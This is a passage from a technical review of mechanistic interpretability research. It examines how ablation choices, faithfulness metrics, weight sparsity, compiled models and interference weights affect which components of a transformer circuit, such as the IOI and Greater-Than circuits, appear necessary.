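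The hand-found circuits looked much better under optimal ablation than under other ablation methods. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other methods, searches found circuits that were smaller than the hand-found ones and had a divergence 70–85% lower. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-found circuits are close to optimal for their size, which overstates the result for Greater-Than. But their results suggest that spoofing accounts for much of those circuits' apparent failure.

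Like mean ablation, optimal ablation misses any contribution that is the same on every prompt, because a constant can replace it. It also doesn't reveal which components can substitute for others.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often choose a threshold by comparing the faithfulness of the circuits it produces. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. They ran four search methods up to 30 times per task on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and an acronym-completion task. They then compared circuits of the same size, found by the same method on the same task.

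They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They measured behaviour on another 100 prompts by counting how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, on Greater-Than, a valid year. For both measures, they replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts. In a sizeable minority of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had worse behaviour.

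| Search method | Pairs in which faithfulness preferred the worse circuit | Average loss in behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The losses are small, and with 100 prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so some of these reversals are probably sampling noise. KL divergence and the share of matching answers also measure different things. A slight shift in probability can change the top answer when two options are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere may leave it unchanged. The results are good evidence that faithfulness can't reliably separate closely matched circuits, but they don't show that it often selects a bad one.

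Geng and colleagues found larger errors when they changed the ablation method used for faithfulness and kept the behaviour test the same. They made variants of the hand-found Greater-Than circuit by swapping some of its edges for others. With resampled values, the worse of two variants had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs. With zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the behaviour of the circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 points worse. But "worse" here means worse under resampling, so the comparison partly repeats the finding that different ablation methods favour different circuits.

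The researchers attribute many of the errors to context distortion, their term for the unfamiliar inputs that a circuit's components receive when everything outside the circuit is replaced. They selected 100 pairs in which the wrong preference persisted on new prompts, then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, which reversed the preference in 96 pairs. That count is generous because they tried up to 50 random selections per pair and needed only one to work. In 60 pairs, however, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

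Connections that a threshold excluded can therefore determine which circuit looks better. Some may belong in the circuit, while others may only provide the conditions it needs to work. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, since a restored signal may also carry information that the circuit would never have computed by itself.

Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of equal size, whereas choosing a threshold means choosing between circuits of different sizes. The same problem probably applies, especially in the weak tail, where each additional edge changes faithfulness only slightly. A fall in faithfulness from 90% to 40% is a good reason to reject a threshold, but a rise from 86% to 87% does little to justify adding another hundred edges. Researchers can check such a choice by testing behaviour on new prompts and repeating the comparison with another ablation method. Switching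 to another measure of faithfulness is less useful, because in 1,354 comparisons between automated circuits for these four tasks, the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference alike.

### Joint effects and shared functions

If removing twenty weak heads together destroys a behaviour, the behaviour depends on something in that group under that kind of ablation. If the group preserves the behaviour on its own, it is sufficient under the same conditions. Neither result shows that the heads all do the same job. Some might track word positions while others copy names, and one might matter only because it keeps the residual stream at its usual size.

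Removing many parts can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the task, which may be what happened with the eleven later MLPs in IOI. Researchers can check whether the damage is specific to the task by testing other abilities after the same removal and by removing random sets of the same size and type. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, keeping the LayerNorm scale fixed, or altering only particular paths between components.

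A circuit can fail a group test because it includes an unnecessary component, rather than because it lacks a necessary one. Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which component A does the whole task and two others add 1 and −1, which cancel out. A circuit with A and only one of the other two is incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition, but removing the unnecessary component makes it complete. The large gaps in the IOI completeness test could therefore come partly from unnecessary components.

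McGrath and colleagues ask whether, when one layer produces an effect and another would take over if the first were removed, only the first is responsible or both are. Removal experiments don't settle this. Someone describing how the intact model reaches its answer may need only the first layer, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both.

Researchers have to examine what components do to show that they share a function. Rushing and Nanda gave the Backup Name Movers the input that the Name Movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. This intervention is equivalent to setting every head and MLP between the two groups to zero, so it has the drawbacks of any large ablation. But Rushing and Nanda also saw the backups copy names in ordinary text with the model intact. These heads can perform the same function as the Name Movers, even though their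 scores on IOI sentences are low.

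## Networks whose structure is known or was made sparse

In most of the experiments so far, researchers judged weak components in models whose true circuits nobody knows. Researchers can avoid this problem by compiling a model from a written program, or reduce it by training a model to use few connections. If the tail of weak components makes a circuit depend on the threshold, that dependence should vanish in a compiled model and shrink in a sparse one.

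### Circuits compiled from a program

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from programs. One reverses a list. The other reports, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x", so "a, x, b, x" gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Their correct circuits have 15 and 10 edges.

With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly at any positive τ. Deleting an unused edge changes nothing, so ACDC removes it even at a tiny threshold, whereas deleting a needed edge spoils the output. A very large τ would presumably remove needed edges too, but below that point the exact value doesn't matter because no edge has a small but nonzero effect.

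ACDC did poorly on both models when it replaced activations with ones from other inputs. Miller and colleagues traced the problem in the "x" model to the edge from the input to the only working attention head. The head uses only the token positions from this edge, and these are the same in every input. Resampling leaves them intact, so ACDC drops the edge, which it keeps under zero ablation because zeroing destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues had tried to avoid this by randomising the positions in the corrupted inputs. Miller and colleagues instead changed the answer key to contain only the edges that matter under resampling, and ACDC and two other methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

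Without a weak tail, then, the threshold hardly matters, but researchers still have to decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

Compiled models have no tail because of the way Tracr writes their weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary models. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, keeping most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

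Their circuits use finer units than heads and MLPs. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. To find a circuit, they learned masks much as in Edge Pruning, but they masked nodes instead of edges and trained the masks to get a low loss on the task. They replaced each masked node's activation with its average over the training data. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

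On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

Circuits in these models still depend on a cut-off. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so the target loss determines which marginal nodes belong. The researcher also sets another cut-off during training, the share of weights held at zero. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies this share, training three models from different random starting points at each level of sparsity.

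Sparsity also makes the models less capable. When the total number of weights is fixed, models with fewer non-zero weights predict code less well. Making the model larger improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

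### A circuit with nine edges

One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is active for both single and double marks, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, 32 of which the circuit leaves out.

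A more complicated circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a second head uses that average to select the number of brackets. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes something the model really does.

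Even in this circuit, it is hard to decide whether one component belongs. Another attention layer writes much the same signal as the first head to the same entry of the residual stream, apparently amplifying it. Gao and colleagues left this layer out and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. Wang and colleagues had made the opposite choice in IOI, keeping the fuzzy heads they thought amplified other signals. The extra layer is not completely redundant. On ordinary code, replacing its signal with a scaled copy of the first head's signal raised the loss by about a sixth as much as setting it to zero.

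### Interpretable but unfaithful

A circuit that is easy to read may still misdescribe the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a replication of the weight-sparse method on models trained on simple stories. The replication found that small, interpretable circuits were sometimes unfaithful. As in the original work, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but several further experiments cast doubt on the pruning.

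One researcher invented a nonsense task: continue with "is" if the person in the sentence is male and with "when" if she is female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The difference in size is mildly reassuring, but the model had no reason to have learned the nonsense behaviour, so pruning must have created it through what it deleted.

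Another experiment repeated the pruning 100 times on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The full model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was also right on 81% of prompts in which both people had the same gender. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender prompts.

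Individual nodes also changed roles. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model. In another, an attention head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the text.

The replication also showed how pruning can hide a weak tail. Suppose 20 nodes each push the output towards the right answer by 0.1, for a total of 2.0, and the circuit keeps four of them, for a total of 0.4. LayerNorm, which partly offsets the loss of a single head, also enlarges the signal that remains after pruning. If it enlarges that signal fivefold, the push is back at 2.0 and the other 16 nodes look unnecessary. When the researcher held the normalisation at its value in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding it fixed made circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one,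 so it does not fully solve the problem.

These experiments replaced deleted nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes in the circuit for choosing a pronoun. The criticism also concerns the pruning and does not settle whether sparse training itself is useful.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts. They defended using averages instead on the grounds that unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help. That is plausible for a deletion chosen at random, but a search compares a huge number of deletions and keeps the ones that happen to help, as the nonsense task demonstrates. One proposed remedy is to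 delete varying subsets of the excluded nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination.

### Making an existing model sparse

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every attention link, meaning one head's connection from one token to another, in models that were already trained. They then fine-tuned the models to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss at or below a target. The pressure to close gates increased when the loss was below the target and decreased when it was above.

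GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and links by importance and counted how many it took to reproduce 90% of the logit difference on tasks including IOI and Greater-Than. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. On one prompt that required GPT-2 to copy a sequence of letters, the sparse model needed nine heads instead of 61.

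The drop in links partly follows from the method, because a closed link cannot contribute anything. The drop in heads is better evidence, since the method doesn't penalise the number of heads in a circuit. It shows that the length of the tail of weak contributions depends on training, even when the unit of analysis is still the head.

The sparse model is not a reliable guide to which of the original 61 heads mattered. On IOI and Greater-Than, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in the two versions of GPT-2. For individual links the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganised the computation rather than just removing its unimportant parts. The 52 heads that the sparse model did not need may have mattered in the original.

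Having fewer weights does not guarantee smaller circuits either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares dense vision transformers with ones that had many of their weights pruned. Circuits in the dense models contained 7.3% of the heads and MLP units, and circuits in the pruned models contained 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. The pruned models' circuits were larger whatever penalty the search put on circuit size.

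Pruning can also disrupt a circuit without removing any of its members. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, selected by magnitude. All 26 IOI heads stayed intact, but the Name Movers now worked against the correct name, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. The heads evidently depend on some of the removed neurons.

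### Connections that exist by accident

Some weak connections may have no function at all. A model represents many more features (properties of the text, such as "this is French") than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but a component that reads one of them then also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. This sharing, called superposition, creates connections between features. Turner and colleagues call these connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

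They looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider substitute whose units are easier to interpret, and calculated the virtual weights of all connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits, about 331 million in total. Almost 17 million of these connect input tokens directly to output tokens, but only about 2 million parameters determine them, so training cannot set each one separately.

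In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse.

To find out how common such weights are, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the predictions in either direction:

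effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Varₚ(a),

where a lists the weight's contributions to the logits and Varₚ is their variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability p. If a weight adds 0.2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 10%, half the variance is 0.0018. If the token's probability is 0.01%, it is only 0.000002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect when other parts of the model make its target very unlikely. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

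Removing the least effective 70% of all the weights raised the loss by 0.01, equivalent to lowering the probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Most of the weights in this tail can therefore be removed together with little effect, at least in this model.

There was still no natural place for a cut-off. The weights' effectiveness varied by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful and the least effective made practically no difference. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in between, so a threshold on the size of the effect can't separate them.

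Many of the weights were also helpful. In a larger sample, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, and tens of percent still did when Turner and colleagues counted only the statistically clear cases. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. This small fraction is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Accounting for 99% takes 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million.

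Some large weights were misleading because their effects cancelled out. For a feature that detects line breaks, the largest positive weights came from token positions, but positions also affected the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way. The combined effect was roughly constant, so someone ranking the connections by size would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends on position.

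These measurements cover connections between features in a tiny model, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the tail of weak contributions among GPT-2's heads is interference. But the "utions" weight would turn up in any set of prompts that contain "IN", so a connection that recurs in every run may still be interference. To identify interference, researchers have to check whether the connection improves predictions across the training data, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small.

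### Spread-out computation or the wrong units

A long tail of weak heads could mean that ordinary training spreads a computation over many parts. It could also mean that heads and MLPs are poor units of analysis, so that one compact operation looks like many small contributions. The small circuits of neurons that Arora and colleagues found support the second explanation, as do experiments with a model that is sparse in a different way.

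In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token. For 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep the predicted word at 95% or more of its normal probability when all other neurons were set to zero. The median was 12 neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues then replaced one of these MLPs with an ordinary dense one of 1,024 neurons, trained to give the same outputs. The activity associated with a single sparse neuron was now spread over many dense ones, about 20 of which accounted for 80% of it. Each dense neuron mixed signals from about 150 sparse ones. Someone examining only the dense MLP would see about 20 modest contributions instead of one strong one. The researchers measured which neurons were active together but did not ablate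 them, so the 20 may not all affect the output. The experiment still shows how compression can produce a weak tail.

Better units don't remove redundancy, though. The table shows how well four of the circuits worked alone and how much of the word's probability remained without them.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability with the circuit alone | Probability without the circuit |
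|---|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 97% of normal | 4% of normal |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

Three neurons are enough for the model to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but they are hardly necessary. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. The three neurons would form a faithful but very incomplete circuit, even though they are easy to interpret.

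The two readings are compatible. Ordinary training packs many features into a limited number of dimensions, so a description in heads or dense neurons breaks each feature into pieces. But the choice of units can't fully explain the results of Draye and colleagues, because they counted heads both before and after fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues' model stayed dense even when they described it in tokens and transcoder features. They suspect that better units would make it sparser. They may be right, but until someone finds such units, the density may equally be a property of the computation.

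Sparse networks can show that a task doesn't require a long tail of small contributions, and compiled ones let researchers test search methods against a known answer. Both are weaker evidence about what any particular ordinary model does. Gao and colleagues tried to relate sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with a dense one and learning "bridges" that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they changed a signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second experiment, on predicting a colon or a new line, had a weaker effect.

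Both experiments altered one strong, interpretable signal, so they show that the dense model responds to that signal but not how many of the model's parts normally produce it. To learn whether the weak IOI heads carry fragments of a few compact operations, researchers would have to find better units within GPT-2 small and check whether the tail of weak contributions gets shorter while the circuit stays at least as complete.
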